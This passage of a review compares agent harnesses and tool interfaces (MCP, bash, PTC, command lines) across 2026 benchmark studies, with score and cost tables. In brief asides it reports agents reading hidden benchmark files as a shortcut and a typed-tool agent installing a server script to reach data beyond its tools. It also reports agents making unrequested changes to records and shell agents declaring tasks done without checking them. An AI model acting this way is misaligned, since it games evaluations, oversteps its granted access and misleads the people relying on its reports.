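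Qwen3-Coder-Next's result with SWE-agent seems to come from a technical problem, because in the same-model scores given earlier for the full benchmark, it did about as well with SWE-agent as with mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can change its score substantially. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the limits of individual harnesses when runs took too long, and they acknowledge that these limits aren't equivalent.

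Devstral Small's results are more relevant to the tool interface. It solved only 22 tasks with bash alone and 31 to 54 with the three interactive harnesses that add dedicated tools. The other two models in this study did nearly as well with bash alone as with their best harness. Mistral AI built Devstral Small with the team behind OpenHands, the harness in which it did best. A larger Mistral model also lost 23 points when Fan and colleagues removed every tool except bash and a planning tool. Training for particular tools could explain both results, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

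A bad match between model and harness can also prevent a run from ending properly, even if the model could have solved the task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted clean endings separately from solved tasks for four harnesses on six benchmarks. The harness that most often finished cleanly with a given model wasn't always the one that solved the most tasks. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks rather than coding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, run in a competitor's harness, Claude Code, scored 8.2 points below its own average.

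### Tokens and money

The harness affects cost through the text it sends at every step, the history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool definitions, which are sent at every step, at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

The lightest harness doesn't always use the fewest tokens, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104. Because mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, it used the most tokens of the three harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

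With the same reasoning setting in all three harnesses, Claude Opus 5.5's average cost on the 45 hardest tasks was $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two. In Vals AI's runs with an earlier Opus model, mini-SWE-agent cost almost three times as much as Claude Code, so different reasoning settings may have caused much of that gap.

As in the earlier studies, failed runs add to the cost. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and harness.

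The largest reported difference in token use between harnesses comes from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026). The paper tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points across harnesses. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million versus 28,000 to 37,000).

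The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. OpenCode more often ran out of time with MiniMax M2.5. With both models, it spent about two turns per task without editing a file or running a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose. Goose and OpenHands-SDK had a limit of 40 turns. OpenCode did not have this limit, but most of its runs were shorter than 40 turns.

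The factor of 40 is hard to believe. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, even though a harness normally resends its instructions and the growing history each turn. OpenCode's total averages about 26,000. Goose reports only a single total, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause. If Goose counts only part of what it sends, most of the apparent saving could disappear. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose tokens the study counted the same way, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

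## How much does an agent lose on office work without a shell?

The loss depends mostly on what the catalogue of typed tools leaves out. Mak and colleagues compared agents that had only typed tools with agents that had only bash. The agents with typed tools scored 22 to 25 points lower in a simulated software company and 5 to 7 points lower on financial, consulting and legal work. Letting them combine typed calls in a program recovered at most a third of the loss. In a second study, which used off-the-shelf catalogues, the loss was 35 to 40 points, and giving agents a single general-purpose tool recovered all of it without a shell.

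### Five interfaces and two benchmarks

Mak and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five setups: typed tools alone, bash alone, typed tools with bash, bash with a folder where the agent could save its own tools for later tasks, and PTC. The typed-tool and PTC agents had no shell, a condition the coding studies almost never tested.

The first benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), simulates a software company. The agent uses GitLab for code, Plane for project management, ownCloud for files and Rocket.Chat to message 17 coworkers played by another model. One task is to screen résumés in ownCloud against hiring requirements from the chat. The score gives partial credit for checkpoints, while the pass rate counts only fully solved tasks. Mak and colleagues used 174 tasks.

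The second benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), is closer to desk research. It has 480 tasks collected from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, who estimated that a task takes an experienced professional 1.8 hours on average. The agent gets a project folder with about 166 files. In one short task, it has to find a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. A judge model grades the result against a list of criteria. The score is the share of criteria met, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

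Tokens and costs in the table are averages per task.

| Benchmark | Interface | Model | Score (95% interval) | Pass rate | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Typed tools | Opus 4.8 | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 24.1% | 945,000 | $1.20 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 25.3% | 465,000 | $0.66 |
| | PTC | Opus 4.8 | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 29.9% | 406,000 | $0.64 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 24.1% | 242,000 | $0.54 |
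| | Bash | Opus 4.8 | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 50.6% | 264,000 | $0.37 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 47.7% | 377,000 | $0.56 |
| | Bash and typed tools | Opus 4.8 | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 50.0% | 569,000 | $0.55 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 47.7% | 508,000 | $0.60 |
| APEX-Agents | Typed tools | Opus 4.8 | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 24.2% | 397,000 | $0.73 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 23.3% | 328,000 | $0.52 |
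| | PTC | Opus 4.8 | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 22.3% | 337,000 | $0.61 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 20.6% | 256,000 | $0.48 |
| | Bash | Opus 4.8 | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 30.0% | 215,000 | $0.48 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) | 28.3% | 176,000 | $0.40 |
| | Bash and typed tools | Opus 4.8 | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 29.8% | 396,000 | $0.60 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) | 29.6% | 257,000 | $0.42 |

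On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 scored 24.5 points higher with bash than with typed tools, and GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 points higher. Opus 4.8 fully solved 88 of the 174 tasks with bash and 42 with typed tools. Both models are among the strongest of 2026, but with only typed tools they each solved a smaller share of the tasks than the best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, which completed 30%. That agent could browse and run programs, although the set-ups differ somewhat.

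The gaps on APEX-Agents were much smaller, at 7.4 and 4.8 points, but are unlikely to be due to chance. When Mak and colleagues compared the two interfaces task by task and pooled the models, bash scored 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (95% interval 3.6 to 8.7) and 24.6 points higher on TheAgentCompany (20.6 to 29.0). These pooled gaps count every task equally, while the scores in the table weight some TheAgentCompany tasks more than others.

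Bash was also cheaper. It used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than typed tools and cost 15% to 69% less.

Adding the typed tools to bash brought no detectable gain. The pooled difference was −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (−3.0 to +1.9) and −0.2 on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +1.9), so any benefit is probably no more than about two points. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the extra tools more than doubled token use. The folder of saved tools didn't raise scores either. Dedicated tools also added little to a shell in the coding studies, but in this study they were a poor substitute for one.

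The experimental design may have favored bash. Agents with shells initially read the files that define the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers for information, so Mak and colleagues encrypted those files. Any shortcut they missed would inflate bash's lead. Some typed-tool runs also hit a budget limit, but the median run made only 14 calls on TheAgentCompany and 13 on APEX-Agents, so the limit probably had little effect.

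### Composition or reach?

Using the PTC scores, we can divide the gap between typed tools and bash into one part due to composition and another due mostly to reach. All figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | From typed calls to PTC | From PTC to bash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | +8.0 | +16.5 | +24.5 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | −0.2 | +22.0 | +21.8 |
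| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | −1.0 | +8.4 | +7.4 |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +4.8 |

Composition accounts for a third of the gap in one case and none of it in the other three. In the pooled comparison on TheAgentCompany, PTC scored 3.5 points higher than typed calls (0.8 to 6.2), which is about a seventh of bash's lead over typed calls. On APEX-Agents, PTC scored 1.5 points lower than typed calls, a difference that could be due to chance.

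PTC used 48% to 57% fewer tokens than typed calls on TheAgentCompany and 15% to 22% fewer on APEX-Agents. In the earlier comparisons of JSON and code, composition also reduced token use more reliably than it improved results.

The APEX-Agents result is also evidence that bash's lead doesn't come simply from the typed-tool agent lacking a calculator. A PTC agent can do arithmetic in Python, yet it scored no higher than the typed-tool agent, which had to work out every figure itself.

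However, these agents didn't use much composition. A PTC program typically made two typed calls, whereas a bash call on TheAgentCompany typically contained four commands. Office tasks may offer few chances to batch typed calls, because an agent often has to read a message or document before it knows what to do next. The experiment measures how much models gain from PTC when they choose how to use it. A model with more practice could gain more.

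### Was the Python runtime at fault?

On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of PTC calls succeeded, compared with 93.3% of typed calls and 92.1% of bash calls. If programs crashed because the runtime was poor, part of the 16-to-22-point gap between PTC and bash reflects bad engineering rather than limits on what PTC can do.

Some extra failures are to be expected, because one failed typed call can bring down the whole program. Suppose typed calls fail independently and a program makes two of them. The expected success rates are then

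$$0.933^2 \approx 0.87 \quad \text{(TheAgentCompany)}, \qquad 0.909^2 \approx 0.83 \quad \text{(APEX-Agents)}$$

The actual rate on APEX-Agents was 86.2%, slightly better than this estimate, but on TheAgentCompany it was 22 points worse, so something else must have caused failures there. Mak and colleagues suggest that models had trouble coordinating calls and handling errors mid-program. Their figures combine the two models, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.5, which gained nothing from PTC on this benchmark, caused most of the failures.

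The paper's analysis of failed tasks points to another technical problem, which giving the agent wider access wouldn't prevent. PTC had the highest share of failures in which the agent's final message was cut off.

An agent whose program fails can try again and may still complete the task. How much it has to redo depends on the runtime. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a notebook-like runtime in which an agent can run part of a program, inspect the result, and reuse stored variables after an error. If the runtime doesn't keep variables between programs, the agent has to repeat the calls that worked, which may mean sending the same message to a coworker twice. Mak and colleagues say that their runtime was restricted to the catalogue, but not whether it kept variables.

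On APEX-Agents, programs failed no more often than expected and bash still led PTC by 7 to 8 points, so a faulty runtime probably explains little of that gap. On TheAgentCompany, a faulty runtime could explain several points. The pooled gain of 3.5 points is therefore best read as a low estimate of the gain from composition there, and the 21.2-point gap between PTC and bash as a high estimate of the gain from reach. That gap also includes the effect of the models' greater practice with bash.

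### What the catalogues left out

Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools for TheAgentCompany, which has none of its own. Of these, 19 are for GitLab, 15 for ownCloud, 11 for Plane and 9 for Rocket.Chat. The other six list, read and write files in the agent's workspace, including spreadsheets, documents and presentations.

None of the 60 tools can run a program, so an agent can commit code with `gitlab_commit_files` but can't execute it or run the project's tests. This is a serious handicap in a software company, and the gap between interfaces was widest on software-engineering tasks. Typed-tool agents mostly failed because they handed in incomplete work or hit access or environment errors. Agents with shells more often declared a task finished without checking it.

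The catalogue also lacks some ordinary operations. It can create a merge request, which proposes a change to a GitLab project, but has no obvious tool for accepting one or for deleting a repository. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the benchmark's tasks is to delete every repository. That study adapted the same benchmark to a far larger catalogue, which it generated mostly from the services' own interface descriptions. The larger catalogue has 1,085 tools for GitLab and 520 for Rocket.Chat.

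Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave the agent those tools but also left it its shell, Python interpreter and file editor, because they considered all three necessary for the tasks. Tools covering all of the company's services therefore wouldn't have closed the gap in the study by Mak and colleagues. A developer could add a tool that runs tests, but if it executes whatever code the agent has just written, it is effectively a shell.

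A larger catalogue also makes the right tool harder to find. Six models scored 8.4 points lower on average when they had to search the catalogue than when they received only the tools they needed. GPT-5 lost 2 points and GPT-5-mini lost 17, so this may be a minor problem for the strongest models.

The scripts that agents saved for later use give a rough idea of which typed tools were missing. On TheAgentCompany, most of the popular scripts did things a typed tool could also do. Agents used a script for handling ownCloud files in 122 runs, while they used one for recognising text in scanned PDFs in 8. Of 378 recorded uses of the 15 most popular scripts, only 28 involved a script with no typed counterpart. But agents save only what they expect to need again, so the count omits one-off commands, such as those for building a particular project.

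APEX-Agents came with its own tools, which should make it a fairer test of a typed catalogue, but Mak and colleagues gave the typed-tool agent less than the benchmark's designers had intended. The agent had the 20 typed tools for calendars, chat, mail, files, PDFs, documents, spreadsheets and presentations, but Mak and colleagues moved the benchmark's standard code-execution tool to the bash condition. Vidgen and colleagues had told agents to use that tool for calculations, and the agents in their runs used it more than any other.

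Without a shell, the agent lost only 5 to 7 points. The remaining tools can read all the main file types, and 422 of the 480 tasks require only a written answer. With all five interfaces, most failures came from overlooked requirements, misapplied professional rules, or wrong numbers and formats. A shell may help with the numbers, but not with choosing an accounting definition. In corporate law, the five interfaces had similar scores.

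Judging by the saved scripts, the shell seems to have helped on this benchmark with files that were awkward to handle. Agents used a general text-extraction script in 254 runs and a script for recognising text in PDFs in 53, and several other scripts recalculated spreadsheets. Vidgen and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. The successful attempts were only 3 percentage points more likely to have used code, which is consistent with a small benefit.

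### Off-the-shelf catalogues

Most companies install an existing MCP server rather than write 60 tools for one set of tasks, and those servers vary greatly in quality. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular open-source servers without changing them. The servers were for ServiceNow's platform for managing IT services, GitLab, and ERPNext, which handles business records such as invoices and orders. The researchers work at ServiceNow.

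The 729 tasks were fairly short, such as ordering an item, filtering a list or creating a linked set of records. For each one, the researchers reset the platform, ran the agent and checked the platform's records or the agent's answer. They compared an agent that had the server's typed tools, a terminal agent that could send requests directly to the platform, and an agent that clicked through the website in a browser. None of the agents had documentation in the main test.

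The last column but one covers only the 444 tasks of types that all three agents could in principle perform.

| Model | Typed tools | Terminal | Gap | Gap on feasible tasks | Cost per task, typed / terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 39.8 | 21.1 | $0.51 / $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 39.5 | 18.8 | $0.58 / $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.5% | 34.7 | 15.3 | $0.23 / $0.19 |
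| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 40.4 | 21.5 | $0.11 / $0.09 |

Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 required something that none of the server's 83 tools could do, such as placing an order. Excluding those tasks removes about half of the gap. A company deciding whether to install that server could reasonably include them, but they aren't evidence about typed tools in general.

The rest of the gap comes largely from tools that exist but accept too few arguments. A tool for creating an incident report may let the agent fill in only a few fields, while the platform accepts dozens. If the task requires a field the tool leaves out, the agent can't complete it.

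The number of tools is a poor guide to their quality. On the feasible tasks, the gap was 48 to 55 points with ServiceNow's 83 narrow tools. It was only 3 to 8 points with ERPNext's seven tools, which can create, read or update any kind of record, and 4 to 13 points with GitLab's 81 tools.

### One general tool without a shell

Bechard and colleagues then gave the two Claude models a single typed tool, `api_call`, and no shell. The tool sends one request to the platform and returns the answer. Compared with a narrow tool, a call might look like this:

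```
{"name": "create_incident", "arguments": {
   "short_description": "Laptop will not start"}}

{"name": "api_call", "arguments": {
   "method": "POST",
   "path": "/api/now/table/incident",
   "body": {"short_description": "Laptop will not start",
            "impact": "2", "category": "hardware"}}}
```

With this tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79.2% at $0.25 each. Both did at least as well as they did in the terminal, for a fifth to about a quarter of the cost.

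PTC lets an agent combine tool calls in code but doesn't add to what the tools can do, and it recovered little of the gap in one study. In the other study, `api_call` recovered all of the gap by letting the agent do more, though still one call at a time. The tasks, models and catalogues differ, but together the results are good evidence that typed-tool agents are limited mostly by what their tools can't do, and much less by having to make one call at a time.

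The terminal agent also had little need to combine commands on these tasks. In Sonnet's ServiceNow runs, 97.3% of its commands used `curl`, a program that sends web requests, so it mainly used the shell as a clumsier `api_call`. It also had to quote the JSON correctly for the shell, which caused errors.

Bechard and colleagues expect the terminal to do relatively better on larger jobs, where loops and filtered output would save more. This is plausible, but these tasks were too short to test it. On TheAgentCompany, a general tool like `api_call` could make up for missing GitLab operations but couldn't run a test suite.

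A developer who gives an agent `api_call` loses some of the predictability of a narrow catalogue. As with a shell, the developer can tell little from the tool's schema about what the agent will do, because the tool can make any request that the account allows, although only on one platform. The narrow ServiceNow catalogue was also less restrictive than it looked. On 12 tasks, the typed-tool agent used one of its tools to install a script on the server and then reached data that no tool offered.

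The gap was smaller for weaker models. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B scored about 23 points higher with the terminal than with typed tools. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they scored 23 to 31 points lower in the terminal but only 5 to 14 points lower with typed tools. A tool catalogue that can't perform most of the tasks limits a strong model more than a weak one. This supports the claim by Wang and colleagues that the gap widens with capability. They attributed the widening to skill with programs, but here the cause seems to be operations missing from the catalogue.

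### Where the terminal did worse

The terminal's advantage over typed tools disappeared where the tools suited the job. On 126 tasks that create ERPNext records, agents solved 64.9% with typed tools and 64.1% with the terminal, averaged over the four main models, and used about half as many tokens with typed tools. The two approaches also tied on ten searches of ServiceNow's knowledge base, but there the typed-tool agent used nearly 30 times as many tokens as the terminal agent.

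The browser agent outperformed the terminal agent on some tasks because a few actions take effect only in the browser. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and received a success message, but nothing changed because the setting depends on the browser's cookies. It solved none of the ten tasks involving this feature, while the browser agent solved 95% on average.

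The browser agent also did better on GitLab's social actions, such as following a user or starring a project, scoring 81% to the terminal agent's 71%. It led by 75% to 68% on GitLab's reading tasks, mostly because the website displays information that the terminal agent had to reconstruct, such as who had made the most changes. But overall, the two agents scored within about a point of each other for three of the four models, and the browser agent cost more than twice as much with every model.

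Success rates also leave out side effects, because the graders checked only that the requested result existed. On tasks that asked only for information, the terminal agent changed something in 9 of 465 runs and the typed-tool agent in 2 of 466. Both numbers are low, but an unrequested change to real company records could matter more than a failed task.

Giving an agent both a terminal and a browser helped only the stronger of the two models tested. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 78.7% with the terminal alone to 81.4% with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 72% and cost more than three times as much, because it used the browser for jobs such as filtering lists, which it could have done with a few requests from the terminal.

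## Does the form matter when both interfaces can do the same things?

When an agent can reach the same functions through MCP tools or a command line, neither form consistently has a higher success rate. Weaker models sometimes do much better with one form, but which one varies by model and task. The strongest models in these tests solve about as many tasks with either. Token use varies more than success rate, and it depends more on the harness than on the form.

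In the office studies, most of the typed-tool agents' deficit came from operations missing from their tools. Three studies from 2026 try to remove this gap in functions by offering the same ones in both forms.

### The same actions in two notations

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, matched the two forms most strictly. For each of three simulated environments, they defined one list of allowed actions and their arguments. Their software presented the list to one agent as MCP tools and to the other as commands. A search in an online shop looks like this in the two forms:

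```
{"name": "webshop__search", "arguments": {"query": "lavender pillow"}}

bench webshop search --query 'lavender pillow'
```

The harness translated both into the same internal action and ran it with the same code. The command-line agent could type one `bench` command per turn, but it didn't have a shell, so it couldn't use pipes, scripts or other programs. The two agents could therefore take the same actions and had equally little ability to combine them. They differed only in how they read about their actions, how they wrote them and how the harness worded its replies.

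The environments were ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), with 334 tasks in total. The ALFWorld score is the percentage of tasks solved, while the other two give partial credit.

| Model | ALFWorld: commands / MCP | WebShop: commands / MCP | ScienceWorld: commands / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
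| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Commands score higher in 10 of the 18 comparisons and average 61.1 against 59.6 for MCP. Without Qwen3-14B's result on ALFWorld, MCP leads by half a point. That result is the only ALFWorld difference that clearly exceeds chance if we treat the runs as independent. Token use is just as mixed, with MCP using fewer tokens in 10 of the 18 comparisons.

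Qwen3-14B solved 76 of the 134 chores with commands and 27 with MCP. Its attempted actions failed at the same rate, 22.6%, with both forms, so malformed JSON doesn't explain the gap. The model must mostly have chosen worse actions with MCP. It's unclear why tool definitions should have that effect on this model, when the next larger Qwen model did slightly better with them.

The "different behaviors" in the title refer to a comparison of 2,004 pairs of runs, in which 94.3% of pairs diverged at some point, usually early. A divergence can be as small as opening a different cupboard first. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often two runs diverge after a trivial change of wording, so the 94.3% has no baseline.

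In another test, they froze the agent at a given moment and changed one part of the interface at a time. When Qwen3-32B had to answer with a command instead of a JSON call, the share of unusable answers on ALFWorld rose from about 1% to almost 90%. In complete runs with commands, however, only 5.7% of the same model's actions failed for any reason. The frozen test, which used a reconstructed history and more random sampling, evidently exaggerates the problem.

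The interface can also affect how consistently an agent solves an issue, which a success rate alone doesn't show. *The Devil Is in the Interface* found similar solve rates for six coding interfaces with similar capabilities. But adding small dedicated tools to bash raised the estimated chance that Qwen3Coder-30B would solve an issue in all nine attempts from 2.0% to 9.4%.

### Long office tasks with generated commands

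Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *MCP vs. CLI*, with stronger models and much longer tasks. They built two simulated businesses, with 113 and 140 MCP tools, and generated one command from each tool's schema. The MCP agent saw the tool definitions, while the command-line agent got a short note pointing to the program and its help pages. Each of the 50 tasks usually took 50 to 100 tool calls, and each agent attempted every task at least four times.

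In the business with more data, where tasks required searching many records, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 17.7% of tasks with commands and about 8.5% with MCP. In the other business, it succeeded on 7.3% with commands and 11.8% with MCP. If each business had half the tasks, the first difference is borderline statistically significant and the second could easily be due to chance. The claim that the better form depends on the type of task is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

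For the newer models, the table shows averages per run, except for time, which is a median. The success rates are the cost per run divided by the published cost per solved task.

| Model | Interface | Success | Turns | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | MCP | 15% | 16.0 | 2.23 million | 423 s | $2.84 |
| | Commands | 14% | 42.2 | 3.85 million | 597 s | $3.52 |
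| GPT-5.5 | MCP | 14% | 22.0 | 3.46 million | 223 s | $3.51 |
| | Commands | 16% | 45.2 | 2.40 million | 267 s | $2.11 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the form matters much less for these models. The data are consistent with this, but about 200 runs per row are too few to rule out a difference of 7 points in either direction.

GPT-5.4's results suggest that the gap might shrink as a model makes fewer query mistakes, because it then has less to gain from an interface that prevents them. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 failed 36% of the grading criteria because of badly constructed queries when it used MCP and 23% when it used commands. With reasoning turned on, these figures fell to 16% and 10%.

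Commands took more than twice as many turns as MCP tool calls with both models, but cost more with Opus 4.8 and less with GPT-5.5. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to the harnesses. Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to files, while GPT-5.5 ran in a harness that kept them in the history and resent them with every request.

### One GitHub job in seven harnesses

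The commands in those two studies were new to the models. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) used a real command-line program instead. Its single task has six steps on a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contains. One agent had GitHub's MCP server with 44 tools, and the other had a shell with `git` and GitHub's own program, `gh`. The researchers checked the repository after each run instead of trusting the agent's report.

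The researchers used seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination. Two of the harnesses, pi and Tau, can't use MCP. In the other five, 16 of 19 runs succeeded with each form. When they repeated the runs with their two locally hosted models, 25 of 29 succeeded with each form.

The table gives the median number of input tokens in successful runs, with the number of those runs in brackets.

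| Harness | Command line | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 (4) | – |
| Tau | 16,459 (4) | – |
| Codex | 82,378 (4) | 1,325,312 (2) |
| Hermes | 83,954 (3) | 70,836 (4) |
| opencode | 137,800 (3) | 130,382 (4) |
| qwen-code | 297,649 (4) | 219,075 (3) |
| Claude Code | 410,797 (2) | 235,892 (3) |

Within the command-line runs, the total ranged from 10,892 tokens with pi to 543,139 with Claude Code. Differences between models account for part of this range, but the same model, GLM-5.2, used 13,588 tokens in pi and 322,868 in qwen-code. The long instructions and built-in tools that large harnesses send with every request probably explain much of the difference.

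MCP did not consistently raise or lower token use. In the 13 cases where the same model completed the task in the same harness with both forms, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The 29-fold ratio, from Codex, is based on the midpoint of two runs, one that used 231,797 tokens and one in which a small model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 13 ratios, from 0.61 to 1.30, are close enough to 1 that such variation could explain them.

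These runs, all on a single task, show that agents can do this job without an MCP server and that the choice of harness can multiply its token use by 20. They don't establish MCP's typical token use, which would depend on the service, the server and the length of the job. They also don't show that the two forms are equally reliable, because with 16 successes in 19 runs on each side, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 23 points either way. The repeated runs narrow that interval for this task but don't measure reliability on other tasks. GitHub is also a favourable case for the command line, because many services have no program as mature as `gh`.

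### What a catalogue costs in context

Advocates of the command line often argue that MCP wastes tokens on tool definitions. An ordinary harness sends the whole catalogue with every request. Suppose the harness's own instructions take $F$ tokens, the catalogue takes $S$, and each turn adds $d$ tokens to the history. Over $n$ requests, the model then processes roughly

$$n(F + S) + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

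input tokens. The catalogue's cost grows with the number of requests, but a tool that saves requests can pay for it, because the last term grows with the square of $n$.

With $F = 3{,}000$, $S = 7{,}500$ and $d = 550$, ten requests come to about 130,000 tokens. Without the catalogue, 18 requests come to about 138,000. The three values are guesses, but the totals are close to those of GPT-5.6 Terra in opencode, which used 129,114 tokens for nine tool calls with MCP and 137,800 for 17 shell calls. One typed call such as `create_pull_request` may replace several shell commands, which would explain why MCP sometimes used fewer tokens despite the space its tool definitions take up.

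A larger catalogue of tools easily reverses this. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, which compares the two without experiments, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a GitHub server with 80 tools takes about 55,000 tokens, so ten requests would process more than 600,000. They estimate that two small tools, one for finding definitions and one for using them, would reduce the initial 55,000 tokens to about 170.

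Hermes already works this way. Its median token use with MCP was about a third of the median for the four harnesses that send every definition. But Hermes also used relatively few tokens without MCP, so the loading method may explain only part of that difference.

Vendors' discounts on repeated text make the definitions much cheaper. With a 90% discount, Alier Forment and colleagues calculate a median cost of 2.9 cents for successful command-line runs and 3.5 cents for MCP runs in the five harnesses that support both. The definitions still take up room in the model's context.

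### Familiar commands, help pages and quotation marks

An agent can use a command line without definitions only if its model learned the commands in training. Models are trained on many examples of `git` and `gh`, but agents had to look up the commands that Hou and colleagues generated, which accounts for some of the extra turns. A help page is in effect a tool definition that the agent reads on demand. It saves context when the agent needs few commands, but each lookup takes at least one turn.

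Familiarity may also affect which interface an agent chooses. When Hou and colleagues offered models both MCP and unfamiliar commands, the models almost always used MCP. Alier Forment and colleagues saw more mixed behaviour in 21 earlier runs with the GitHub server attached and the shell unrestricted. Six runs used only MCP tools, six used only the shell, six used both and three used no tools.

In the GitHub study's main runs, the smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B, failed only twice, both times with the command line, and it succeeded with MCP in the same two harnesses. This counts against familiarity being decisive, because small models should then struggle most with MCP. The model could use both forms, since it also completed the job cheaply in pi's and Tau's shells.

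Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, designed a small test that could separate the effect of a model's familiarity with a tool from the effect of the interface's form. He wrote a program for controlling terminal sessions, offered it as both an MCP tool and a command, and compared it with `tmux` and `screen`, two established programs that do the same job. Claude Code attempted each of three tasks ten times with each option. He later wrote in *What if you don't need MCP at all?* (2025) that both forms "can be efficient if you take care".

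Commands also have stricter rules for quotation marks. In one WebShop run, the agent searched for men's shirts with the first of these lines, and the apostrophe ended the quoted text too early:

```
bench webshop search --query 'men's dress shirts'
bench webshop search --query "men's dress shirts"
```

The harness rejected the command, and the agent tried again without the apostrophe. It later ran out of steps, while the MCP agent completed the purchase. Across WebShop, all six models had fewer failed actions with MCP, by 1 to 9 points. Models can make mistakes with JSON too, and in another run Gemini left out the level of nesting that holds the arguments.

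The interfaces also return results in different forms. Malik and colleagues point out that the output of `ls` varies between operating systems and that an added header line can make a pipeline's count wrong, whereas a typed result keeps its field names. But a tool's author can choose to return plain text even with MCP, as Zechner did.

Finally, a real shell can pipe a long result through a filter, as in the invoice example, while an MCP tool without a suitable filter returns everything. But a shorter result doesn't guarantee a faster run. In Ranger's *The Hidden Cost of Fewer Tokens*, a company's test of two equivalent browser tools, the MCP version used more tokens but finished sooner.

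### How equal were the two sides?

The studies achieved equal reach in different ways, and none of them compares a typed catalogue alone with a complete shell.

| Study | MCP side | Command-line side |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Generated tools | Generated commands, one per turn, no shell |
| Hou and colleagues | Generated tools | Generated commands with help pages |
| Alier Forment and colleagues | GitHub's tools, plus a shell without GitHub credentials | A shell with `gh` and `git` |

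Shi and colleagues gave both interfaces exactly the same functions, but only by removing everything that makes a shell more than another notation for calling them. Hou and colleagues let both interfaces perform the same operations on the business servers, but don't say whether the agent could pipe results into other programs. If it could, that ability may explain part of the commands' lead with Opus 4.6.

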